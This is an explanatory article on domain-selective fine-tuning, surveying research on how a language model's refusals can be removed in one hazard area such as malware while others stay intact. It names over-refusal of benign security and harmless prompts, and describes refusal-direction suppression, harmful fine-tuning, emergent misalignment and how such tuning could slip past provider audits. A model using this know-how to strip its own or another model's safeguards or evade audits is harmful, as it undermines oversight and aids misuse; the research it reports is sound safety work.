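# Domain-selective fine-tuning: removing a language model's refusals in one hazard area

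## Refusals, fine-tuning and what it means to unlock one hazard area

Domain-selective fine-tuning is further training that makes a language model comply with harmful requests in one hazard area, such as malware or weapons chemistry, while it still refuses most other harmful requests. That hazard area is the target area, and the model before this training is the parent model. Researchers disagree about how well the loss of refusals can be confined to the target area, and about how much it would add to the harm people can do with a model. Both disagreements start with where refusals come from.

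### How safety training produces refusals

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing, some of it harmful. The resulting base model has only a weak tendency to refuse requests. Developers add most of the refusals afterwards.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's safety training. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written specification of which outputs are safe. In a supervised stage, a reasoning model receives a prompt and the specification for its category, then writes its reasoning and an answer. A second model discards the unsafe answers. The model being trained learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the prompts alone. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, it generates its own answers,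 and training reinforces those with higher reward scores.

OpenAI trained its models up to o3 either to comply fully or to decline. This approach proved brittle. Yuan and colleagues show that o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about pyrotechnics but refused a more suspicious wording that asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can still score well.

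In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested three methods of training models to refuse, each on the same three small base models. Their main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully, as judged by another model. On one standard set of harmful requests, training lowered the rate for Llama-3.1-8B from 65.5% to 34.3%, 6.7% or 1.2%, depending on the method. It also increased over-refusal, the tendency to decline harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous. The same model declined 6% of such prompts before training and between 34% and 60% afterward. Over-refusal also rose in the other two models, except in one version of Gemma-2-9B, where it stayed below 1%.

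Safety training does not delete what the model learned from its original text. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), describes it as a thin covering over that knowledge. Further training can wear the covering away.

### Fine-tuning, and who can do it

A January 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) defines fine-tuning as training a finished model further on a smaller, tailored dataset. Developers use it to train refusals into their models. Their customers mostly use it for more routine purposes, and OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, recommends it for tasks like classification and producing text in a fixed format. People other than the developer can fine-tune a model in two settings.

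In the first, the provider runs the training as a service. The customer uploads examples, the provider fine-tunes its own safety-trained model on them, and the customer uses the result through the provider's servers. Huang and colleagues point out that the customer controls only the choice of data, while the provider can filter the data, alter the training and decide whether to deploy the resulting model. Providers do not usually repeat the safety training after each job, because it costs too much and could undo the improvement the customer paid for.

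OpenAI and Microsoft both test models after fine-tuning. OpenAI's guide lists 13 safety categories, each with a pass threshold, and the company blocks a fine-tuned model that fails too often in any of them. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks on both the training data and the finished model for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. The document dates from when GPT-4o was Microsoft's most advanced tunable model.

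OpenAI is closing its self-serve version of this route. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retiring products, the company closed the service on May 7, 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and will accept no new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027, even from active customers. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

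The second setting is open-weight models, whose parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can train them further on their own hardware. Nobody inspects the training data or tests the resulting model unless the person doing the training chooses to. *TamperBench* (2026), a collection of tests for how well safeguards survive modification, notes that safety evaluations often cover only the original model, which makes the safeguards look stronger than they are.

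*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that this problem is not limited to open-weight models, since researchers have shown the same weakness in a closed model that its provider offered for fine-tuning, and most commercial providers offer it. The technical point was sound, but the description of the market is now out of date, at least for OpenAI. Each provider that stops offering fine-tuning leaves open-weight models with a larger share of the problem.

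### Two measurements against the parent

Domain-selective fine-tuning differs from other damage to a model's safeguards in that the refusal rate (the share of harmful test requests that a model declines) falls a lot inside the target area and only a little outside it. The fall outside the target area is called spillover. Both falls are measured against the parent model's own rates.

A modified model's refusal rates need to be compared with its parent's, because the parent may already refuse few prompts in some areas. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, scored two small safety-trained models in seven areas before and after removing their refusals in one. Before any change, the version of Qwen they used refused every prompt in the toxicity test but only 32% of those in the privacy test. A modified version that refused 32% of privacy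 prompts would have lost nothing in that area, but it would look badly damaged to someone who had not seen the baseline.

One version of Qwen modified to target cybersecurity went from refusing 93% of cybersecurity prompts to refusing 10%, and its refusal rate fell by no more than about ten points in any other area, which fits the definition well. The matching version of Mistral went from 67% to 6% in cybersecurity, but its refusal rate also fell 30 points in an area labeled "safety", so it fits the definition much less well.

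There is no agreed line between a small fall in refusals and a large one. Mushtaq and colleagues flag falls of more than 15%, but whether a fall passes that threshold can depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a share of the parent model's refusals. In the Qwen example, the largest fall outside the target area was from 35% to just under 25%, which is about ten percentage points, or nearly a third of the parent's refusals in that area.

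The table below compares domain-selective fine-tuning with two other outcomes, using invented figures of roughly the size that published studies report. General refusal removal removes refusals in every area. Accidental weakening may happen when a customer trains a model on harmless material for an ordinary purpose. The figures are refusal rates in percent, except in the last two rows, which give falls in percentage points.

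| Area tested | Parent model | Domain-selective (target: malware) | General refusal removal | Accidental weakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 93 | 10 | 6 | 78 |
| Weapons chemistry | 98 | 92 | 9 | 85 |
| Fraud | 90 | 83 | 8 | 74 |
| Hate speech | 97 | 96 | 5 | 88 |
| Self-harm | 95 | 94 | 7 | 86 |
| Privacy | 40 | 37 | 4 | 29 |
| Fall in malware | – | 83 | 87 | 15 |
| Average fall elsewhere | – | 4 | 77 | 12 |

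Distinguishing the three cases requires both the malware row and the other rows. The malware row alone does not separate domain-selective fine-tuning from general removal, and the other rows alone could make the domain-selective model look safer than the accidentally weakened one. A single average over all six areas works poorly because it puts the domain-selective model (69%) within five points of the accidentally weakened one (73%).

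Accidental weakening is the least predictable of the three. Huang and colleagues cite several studies in which training on harmless data made a model less safe, but in the measurements their survey reproduces, training on a harmless sentiment-classification task barely changed the harmfulness score. The size of the effect evidently depends on the data and the training.

A refusal rate also depends on what the tester counts as a refusal. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, count any reply that contains one of ten fixed phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A GPT-5-style reply that withholds everything dangerous and offers general advice might contain none of these phrases, and so might a page of gibberish. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, use a scorer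 that gives low marks to replies that don't refuse but contain nothing specific. An attack success rate measured that way is not just 100% minus the refusal rate, so a fall in refusals need not bring an equal rise in harmful answers.

### Who might want it

A person with one harmful aim, such as writing malware, needs only that area unlocked. But they have no particular reason to preserve the model's other refusals, such as those for hate speech, and if they run an open-weight model at home, removing refusals generally would work just as well. In that case, selectivity is mostly a by-product of training on one subject.

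Keeping the other refusals is useful when someone else will examine the model. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) notes that harmful fine-tuning jobs can escape notice, and proposes that providers audit each job by comparing the model before and after it. Huang and colleagues add an odder motive that applies only to hosted services. A customer might break a model's safeguards to draw harmful output from the provider's servers and get the provider into legal trouble. They think customers who upload harmful data by accident are more common.

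Some professionals also face refusals because their work looks like misuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that models declined 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (closing off weak points before an attacker finds them) and 34.3% of requests for malware analysis. Models refused requests containing words like "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutral ones. Saying that the work was authorized made refusals more likely. A security team facing these refusals has good reason to want fewer of them in cybersecurity, but no reason to want them gone in other subjects. OpenAI has tried to meet this need with cyber-permissive versions of its models for vetted users. Mushtaq and colleagues make the same case for medicine, where a specialized model needs to give advice that a general chatbot should perhaps withhold.

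The same two measurements can therefore give similar results for a misuser's model and a hospital's. They show what changed in the model, but establishing the purpose of the change requires other evidence.

### What counts as an area

The definition depends heavily on the word "area", and what counts as an area depends on how each test sorts its prompts. Park and colleagues use 11 categories, each with five subcategories. Malware is its own category and includes spyware. But cybercrime is listed under illegal activity; data theft and surveillance are under privacy violation; and identity theft and phishing are under fraud. Weapons are listed under illegal activity, while weapon making is under physical harm. A request for a program that steals people's bank details could reasonably go under at least four of the 11 categories.

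Other schemes divide hazards differently. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorts 300 requests into ten topics. Hacking, fraud, privacy and weapons are separate topics, but another topic, "illegal activities", could cover any of the four. OpenAI's 13 fine-tuning checks put advice on all kinds of illicit acts under one heading.

Researchers who need hazard categories that don't overlap have to create them. When Orgad and colleagues tested whether a change based on malware prompts carried over to privacy violations, they first had to exclude prompts that belonged to both, such as requests for malware that steals personal data. By contrast, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) uses ten categories from a standard labeled set and lets one prompt count in several.

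This affects both measurements. If a tester files requests for data-stealing malware under privacy, a model unlocked for malware will refuse fewer "privacy" requests, and the tester will mistake this for spillover. A very broad heading can instead hide the effect, because a collapse in malware refusals appears as a modest dip in "illicit" ones. Mistral's 30-point drop in "safety" is hard to interpret for this reason. Mushtaq and colleagues found that prompts from their safety set lay closer than the others to the cybersecurity pattern in the model's internal activations. The model may represent the two subjects similarly, or the two sets of prompts may partly overlap in content.

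### Three views

On the first view, all areas share one refusal mechanism, so training that weakens refusal in one area will weaken it in the others. The closest evidence comes from Orgad and colleagues, who found that disabling the parameters behind harmful answers in one category also reduces harmful answers in others.

On the second view, refusals are partly separate by subject, and fine-tuning can remove them one subject at a time. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that some categories have their own signal, separate from a general harm signal, that can trigger a refusal.

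On the third view, a model's ability matters more than its willingness, and the main evidence to watch is capability tests, which measure what a model can do in an area. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* took this approach in August 2025. The company trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared it with other models.

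People who hold the first two views disagree about how large the spillover is and whether removing refusals always causes it or it depends on how the training goes, both of which can be measured. Those who hold the third view ask both groups what a model that has stopped refusing can do for its user that the user could not get elsewhere. The size of the spillover hardly matters if the answer is very little, but if the answer is a lot, it matters how little training it takes to unlock the area and whether anyone testing the model afterwards would notice.

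## The view that refusal is one shared mechanism

Some of the evidence that all hazard areas share one refusal mechanism comes from studies of refusal itself. The rest comes from studies of how models produce harmful answers and how harmful training in one subject spreads to others.

### One direction for refusal

The best-known evidence comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a study of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. A model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a direction is a pattern in those numbers that can be stronger or weaker. For each model, the researchers compared the average activations for harmful and harmless requests and picked out one pattern that separated them, the refusal direction.

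Suppressing this pattern made models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests begin answering them. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

One pattern therefore controlled refusals across a mixed set of requests, as the shared-mechanism view predicts. But Arditi and colleagues scored the 100 requests together, and an overall refusal rate can fall sharply while the model keeps refusing requests in one category. Their method also favors a shared pattern, because averaging over many kinds of harmful request keeps what they have in common and tends to cancel out what is specific to each kind.

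Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B. Suppressing a single direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%. Mistaken refusals of harmless requests did not share a single direction and varied with the task, such as translating a text or judging its sentiment. However, the study compared tasks rather than hazard areas, and its totals don't show whether the remaining refusals of harmful requests were concentrated in particular areas.

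Different kinds of refusal can have different directions and still share one mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found 11 distinct directions, but strengthening any one of them increased all kinds of refusal in much the same way.

One possible explanation is that refusal depends on a fairly crude signal that a request is harmful, whatever the harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this in OLMo-3-7B with 42 pairs of matched requests. The experiment copied parts of the model's internal state from one request to its partner, then measured how far the model's refusals and moral judgments shifted. Copying more and more of the model's representation of morality produced up to 66% of the full shift in moral judgment. The shift in refusal leveled off at about 24% of the full shift,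 close to the 33% that a single harm signal produced by itself.

With so few pairs, the gap between refusal and judgment could be due to chance. Llama-3.1-8B also behaved differently, with its refusals responding to the broad moral representation about as much as its moral judgments did. A single harm signal may explain refusal in only some model families.

### Shared parameters behind harmful answers

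Orgad and colleagues studied what a model needs in order to produce a harmful answer once its refusals are out of the way. They began with harmful requests and harmful answers to them, and estimated how much each parameter contributed to producing those answers. The estimate for a parameter *w* is:

score = *w* × ∂L/∂*w*, where L = −log p(answer | request)

L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns the harmful answer a low probability. The second factor in the score is the rate at which the loss changes as the parameter changes. Multiplying this rate by the parameter's value approximates the effect on the loss of setting the parameter to zero, without testing billions of parameters one at a time. A strongly negative score indicates that the parameter helps produce the harmful answer.

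The researchers averaged these scores over many answers and listed the parameters that contributed most. They then scored all the parameters on ordinary instructions and removed from the list any that were important for those. Finally, they set the parameters still on the list to zero, which is called pruning.

They pruned about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model. When refusals were bypassed, the pruned models' average harmfulness scores were lower by 82% for Llama-3.1-8B, 95% for Qwen2.5-14B and 91% for Qwen2.5-32B. Pruning lowered accuracy on trivia questions by no more than five percentage points. Pruning an equal number of random parameters of similar size had almost no effect.

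The most important test of the shared view was whether parameters identified from one kind of harm were also needed for others. Orgad and colleagues, for example, identified parameters from malware requests alone and then measured harmful answers about physical harm, hate speech and adult content. Harmful answers fell substantially in almost every pairing of categories. The parameters identified from different categories also overlapped considerably, but they had almost no overlap with those behind trivia answers.

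The effect extended to some harmless subjects close to harmful ones. After pruning, Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%.

Orgad and colleagues applied the same method to factual recall to check whether this kind of pruning can isolate any ability, which would mean their result showed little about harm. As they pruned the parameters behind correct trivia answers, the model's ability to produce harmful answers declined roughly in step with its trivia accuracy. The pruning did not separate factual recall from the model's other abilities as it had separated harmful answers. They conclude that the method doesn't separate every ability, but they don't claim that harmful answers are the only thing it can separate.

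Safety training seems to create much of the separation between harmful answers and ordinary abilities. Orgad and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, allowing pruning to lower trivia accuracy by up to ten points. With refusals bypassed, pruning reduced harmfulness by 38.5% in the version that had completed supervised training, and by 94.1% in the next version, which had also learned to prefer better answers over worse ones. The separation was also cleaner in larger Qwen models, and they infer that harmful abilities become more shared as models grow. That inference is weaker than the others, because the test of model size measured this separation and not how much the hazard areas overlap.

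Orgad and colleagues acknowledge a limit that matters for domain-selective fine-tuning. They have shown that these parameters are necessary for harmful answers, but not that they are sufficient. A model that keeps only these parameters stops working altogether. Even if disabling a shared component can stop harmful answers in every area, training a model to answer malware requests may leave its behavior in other areas unchanged.

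The other limit is that these parameters produce harmful answers, while refusals depend largely on other parameters. The team was able to impair either behavior and leave the other intact. A model could use the same parameters to write every kind of harmful answer and still have separate triggers for refusing each kind.

One further result does favor a common trigger. Orgad and colleagues could remove refusals about as well by pruning within five to seven consecutive layers as by pruning throughout the model, whereas the parameters for harmful answers were spread much more widely. If all refusals shared one trigger, we would expect them to depend on a narrow band of layers. But this experiment also used an overall score, so there could be separate triggers in the same few layers.

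### Why narrow training tends to spread

Pruning experiments identify the parts a model needs, but not which parts fine-tuning will change. The best evidence on that comes from research on emergent misalignment, where a model trained on harmful examples in one narrow subject tends to start giving harmful answers in unrelated ones.

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why training produces the broad change when the narrow one would seem to be enough. They found that a model can learn the narrow behavior, but the general version is more stable and more efficient.

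In a research update, *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, the same team measured this for bad medical advice. After ordinary fine-tuning, a model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. To train a narrow version, the team had to penalize changes in the model's behavior outside medicine. That version gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

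They use "efficiency" to mean fitting the training examples well with only a small change to the model. They scaled each version's changes up and down and recorded the loss at each size. The narrow version typically needed larger changes to reach its best fit, and even then its loss was higher than the general version's.

Stability is how well a version withstands disturbance. The researchers added random noise to what each version had learned, and the narrow version's fit to the training examples deteriorated faster at every level of noise. When they removed the penalty from narrow versions and continued training, the models reverted to general misalignment.

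Oddly, a generally misaligned model is better at giving bad medical advice than one trained to do only that. In the discussion below the update, one of the researchers suggested that a narrow model has to recognize whether a question is medical and sometimes fails. Such failures greatly increase the loss.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5, so its average loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6 on 95% of medical questions, but it fails to recognize the other 5% as medical, and on those it gives the bad answer a probability of 0.001. The narrow model then has a higher average probability, 0.57, but also a higher average loss, 0.83. Another participant objected that models recognize medical questions easily, so the check should rarely fail. The researcher had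 offered the explanation as a possibility, and the team had not yet tested it.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a result consistent with this view. None of the 29 training schedules tested for one model and one subject combined an equal or lower training loss with better behavior in other subjects.

All of this research concerns harmful advice, not refusals. The people asking the medical questions wanted good advice, and the model had no reason to refuse them. By analogy, "answer everything" may be easier to learn than "answer questions about malware and refuse other harmful requests". That is plausible, and Mushtaq and colleagues provide some direct support with their finding that removing refusals in one area can cause misalignment in others. But a safety-trained model has already learned to treat some requests differently, which might make an exception for one area easier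 to learn than a rule for medical advice.

### The dispute over emergent misalignment

Researchers also disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues put one model, Qwen2.5-14B, through repeated rounds of harmful and corrective training, mainly on financial advice. They reproduced emergent misalignment. At first, the model seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and then to resist a second round of harmful training.

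The recovery was largely an effect of answer length, because the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, harmful training misaligned the model again. They also did not find the consistent internal change that earlier work had reported at the onset of misalignment. They conclude that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust the phenomenon is, but they do not claim that it is absent.

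The problem with answer length weakens claims about how easily a model recovers, but it casts much less doubt on the finding that narrow training spreads, which Rao and colleagues also observed. On a standard set of harmful requests, they saw no strong sign of misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They concluded that emergent misalignment mostly affects how a model answers harmless questions. A model can therefore become broadly misaligned without losing many of its refusals, which challenges the shared view of refusal more than the answer-length problem does.

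Li, Dai and colleagues raise a different challenge in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (August 2026). They accept that the spread is real, but argue that it closely follows the training data. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's activations. After training, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data, compared with −0.07 without the harmful training.

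The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates the strength of the relationship. Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20, which smooths out noise, and reported the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest, although the pattern appeared across many layers. Their other results also support the relationship. Changing the format of the training data, for example by turning advice into computer code with the same content, cut misalignment by about half on average.

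They also dispute the claim by Soligo and colleagues that different kinds of harmful training produce the same internal pattern of misalignment. In Olmo-3.1, the patterns from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity score of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The patterns from bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Suppressing the insecure-code pattern in the model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

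Orgad and colleagues also pruned parameters linked to one kind of bad advice before fine-tuning a model on another kind. In most cases the harmful behavior then spread less to other subjects, although the model still learned the bad advice. They take this as evidence that the spread depends partly on shared parameters. But they used medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, and Li and colleagues found that these three datasets lie close together in a model's activations. Some of the apparent sharing may come from the datasets' common question-and-answer format.

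If refusals follow the same pattern, malware training would weaken them more in a neighboring area such as fraud than in a distant one such as self-harm. Li and colleagues did not test refusals, so this is only a prediction, but it is more specific than the claim that all refusals weaken together.

### From shared machinery to a failed audit

People who hold the shared view sometimes also conclude that a broad refusal audit would detect a model unlocked in one area, because it would also refuse less in other areas. None of these studies tested that. Orgad and colleagues present their results as insight into how models work, not as a defense ready for use. Soligo and colleagues do suggest monitoring for general misalignment, but by looking for a pattern inside the model rather than counting its refusals.

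The conclusion holds only if training in the target area changes the shared parts of the model and that change reduces refusals elsewhere by more than the audit's threshold. Either condition can fail. Park and colleagues found harm signals specific to particular categories, so training may be able to change those signals instead of the shared parts. The narrow medical model also shows that extra pressure during training can keep a harmful change within one subject, at least for advice.

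A shared mechanism therefore makes spillover likely but not certain, and real spillover may be too small to notice. An audit that left out cybersecurity and flagged falls of more than 15 points would have caught Mushtaq and colleagues' cybersecurity version of Mistral but passed their matching version of Qwen.

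## The view that refusals can be loosened one subject at a time

If each hazard area has its own trigger for refusal, further training could weaken one trigger and leave the others intact, even if refusals in different areas otherwise share many of the same mechanisms. For this view to hold, the triggers need only be separate enough that weakening one has little effect on the others.

Supporters of this view can cite studies of the signals inside models and, since April 2026, commercial models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less often in cybersecurity.

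### Splitting a harm signal in two

Park and colleagues wanted to know what remains of a category's harm signal after subtracting everything it shares with harm in general. They studied three open-weight chat models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and 11 categories: illegal activity, child abuse, hate and violence, malware, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, adult content, political campaigning, privacy violation and tailored financial advice.

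For each category, the researchers assembled 100 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair had nearly the same topic and wording, but one had a harmful purpose, and the model refused only that one. The researchers subtracted the model's average activations on the harmless prompts from its average activations on the harmful ones to get a list of numbers, called the category's harm vector. They computed a general harm vector in the same way from a twelfth set of pairs, drawn about evenly from all the categories.

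They then split each category's vector with a standard piece of geometry called projection:

*r* = *v* − (*v* · *ĝ*) *ĝ*

Here *v* is the category's harm vector, and *ĝ* is the general harm vector *g* scaled to length 1. The dot product *v* · *ĝ* measures how far *v* extends in the direction of *g*. Multiplying this by *ĝ* gives the shared part, and subtracting it from *v* leaves the remainder *r*, which is at right angles to *g*.

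The real vectors have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose the general harm vector is (4, 3). Its length is 5, so *ĝ* is (0.8, 0.6). Take a category whose harm vector is (5, 0):

- *v* · *ĝ* = 5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 4
- shared part = 4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.2, 2.4)
- remainder = (5, 0) − (3.2, 2.4) = (1.8, −2.4), which has length 3

This category has a large signal of its own. Another category, with the vector (4.2, 2.4), has a shared part of (3.84, 2.88) and a remainder of (0.36, −0.48), which has a length of only 0.6, so nearly all of its signal is general harm.

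A remainder might reflect only a category's subject, not harm, so Park and colleagues ran two tests on harmless instructions. In one, they asked the model whether an instruction could cause harm, added a category's remainder to the model's activations, and counted how often the answer changed to yes. In the other, they gave the model the instruction directly, added the remainder, and counted refusals.

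In all three models, the remainders for adult content and for hate and violence most often made harmless instructions look harmful. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects. The other five, including malware and fraud, had little or no effect. The order of the categories by size of effect was almost the same across the three models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97, where 1 means an identical order.

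Rankings for refusals were less consistent across models, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.80. The adult-content remainder caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama. A signal could also make an instruction look harmful without making the model refuse it. In Qwen, the remainder for hate and violence raised the share of harmful judgments by 60.6 percentage points but produced refusals only 1.0% of the time. The remainder for illegal activity raised that share by 5.1 points and produced refusals 7.1% of the time.

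Some categories have their own harm signal, which can trigger a refusal. But the malware result is a problem for this view, because malware is the area people most often propose to unlock separately. If its harm signal is almost entirely the general one, we might expect training that weakens malware refusals to weaken other refusals too. However, the version of Qwen described earlier lost most of its cybersecurity refusals with little effect on its refusals in other areas.

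These results could be reconciled if training does not need a separate harm signal. Park and colleagues conclude that the weak remainders mostly encode the subject of a category. A model that recognizes malware as the subject of a request could learn to comply with requests on that subject, even if it judges their harm the same way it judges any other harm. Park and colleagues did no further training on any of the models, so they did not test this.

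Their method also makes it hard to tell how much the remainders matter in ordinary use. They scaled every remainder to the same length before adding it, so the remainders of length 3 and 0.6 in the example above would have received equal weight, although one is five times as large as the other. The tests therefore show what a remainder can do at a chosen strength, but not how much it contributes when a model refuses a real harmful request. Even if adding a remainder causes a refusal, the remainder may not be necessary for one, because the general harm signal might be enough by itself.

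Park and colleagues' last experiment fits both the separate and the shared view. They added a remainder at one layer, where it contained none of the general harm signal, and measured that signal in later layers. The signal usually rose more than when they added random patterns, so later layers must have turned some of the category's signal into the general harm signal.

That suggests that several separate inputs feed a shared refusal mechanism. Training that cut one input would leave the others working, while training that weakened the shared mechanism would reduce refusals in every subject. The geometry of the signals doesn't show which of these effects ordinary fine-tuning would have.

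### Kinds of refusal are not topics

Joad and colleagues found that 11 different refusal directions all work in much the same way. This is weaker evidence against separating refusals by subject than it seems, because most of their 11 kinds of refusal were not subjects. Four had nothing to do with harm: the model declined because a request was incomplete, had no definite answer, called for something it couldn't do, or assumed that it had a body or a personal life. Another consisted of mistaken refusals of harmless prompts. The remaining six concerned safety or content policy, and only a few of those, such as hate speech and help with crimes, resembled a hazard area.

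Refusals can be grouped by the topic of the request or by the reason for declining it. A model may refuse requests about malware and weapons chemistry for the same reason, such as that both could help with crimes. It may also refuse two malware requests for different reasons, one because it is dangerous and the other because it omits the code the user wants analyzed. Evidence that two reasons have different directions in the model's activations therefore doesn't show that two topics do. Even if all reasons share a mechanism, training might still be able to create an exception for one topic.

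Most pairs of directions in Gemma were only moderately similar, with scores of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost unrelated. The safety-related directions were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests. The clearest division was therefore between refusing because of harm and declining for other reasons, and the hazard areas all involved harm.

Joad and colleagues tested the effect of strengthening each direction on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. In Gemma, strengthening any of the 11 directions raised refusals to at least 92% in both groups. Differences between subjects are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything, although weaker settings showed a broadly similar pattern. One exception was Qwen's direction for incomplete requests, which left refusals at about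 50%, where they had started.

Removing directions gave much less uniform results. In Gemma, removing the direction for any single kind reversed at most 14.1% of the refusals in a mixed set of prompts, while removing one direction drawn from all 11 kinds reversed 81.1%. In Llama, removing the direction for a single kind reversed between 14.1% and 39.1%, and removing the combined direction reversed 69.5%. In Qwen, the single-kind results varied most, from 0.9% to 73.5%, and removing the combined direction reversed 87.1%. Joad and colleagues infer that refusals have a large shared core with more specialized parts around it.

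The removal results matter more here than the strengthening results because domain-selective fine-tuning removes refusals. The removal results show that a model can lose one component of refusal and still refuse many of the requests it refused before. But if that component corresponds to a reason for refusing rather than a subject, removing it would do little to help someone unlock a particular subject.

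A follow-up in November 2026, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova), found a cleaner division between Gemma-2-9B's refusals of harmful requests and its refusals to talk about itself, for example to reveal its hidden instructions. At first the model refused every prompt of both kinds. Disabling internal features linked to harmful content reduced refusals of harmful requests to 55% and left the other kind at 100%. Disabling features linked to self-reference reduced refusals to talk about itself to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful requests. Disabling random features changed neither refusal rate.

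The fall to 35% overstates the change in the model's behavior. That figure came from a simple check for refusal phrases. When another model judged the replies, most of the change was from formal refusals to polite evasions, and the share of replies that were neither rose only from 0% to 10%. The samples were also tiny, with at most 20 prompts of each kind, so one reply changes a percentage by at least five points.

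Khindkar and Povarova also found that the two kinds of refusal differ partly in wording. When they added the harmful-content direction while the model was responding to questions about itself, it usually still refused, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). When they disabled the harmful-content features close to the model's output, its refusals to talk about itself weakened slightly too. Both results would make sense if the two kinds of refusal had separate triggers but partly shared a final stage, much as in Park and colleagues' last experiment.

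Khindkar and Povarova treated drugs and weapons together as harmful content, so none of this evidence separates one hazard area from another. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) tested this more directly and found that selectivity for cybersecurity varied widely across 24 open-weight models and was incomplete even in the clearest case. Spillover was also much greater in Mistral than in Qwen, the two small models discussed at the start. How far refusals separate by subject may depend on the model, in which case neither the shared view nor the separate view will be right about all models.

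### Models trained to refuse less in cybersecurity

While researchers debated mechanisms, OpenAI began selling models with fewer refusals in one subject to security professionals whose legitimate work looks like misuse.

In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that checks users' identities and then relaxes some of the restrictions on security work. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published on April 14, announced that the program would expand to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse legitimate security work less often. The model also had some new abilities, such as analyzing compiled software without its source code.

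OpenAI divided access into tiers. Approved users in the basic tier received existing models with fewer interruptions from safeguards. Only customers who went through further checks could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, and the company began with vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. It warned that it might limit use where it couldn't see what customers were doing, for instance under agreements that prevent it from keeping their data. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) described this approach as part of a wider move among developers from blanket restrictions toward controls based on identity.

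OpenAI released the next version in a limited preview on May 7. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access: the standard GPT-5.5, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialized work such as authorized break-in tests. In OpenAI's examples, the standard model refused to write a working demonstration of a published software flaw. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote one but refused to use it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to use it on a live system.

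OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive on security tasks, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. That makes it an unusually clear commercial example of further training to make a model refuse less in one subject.

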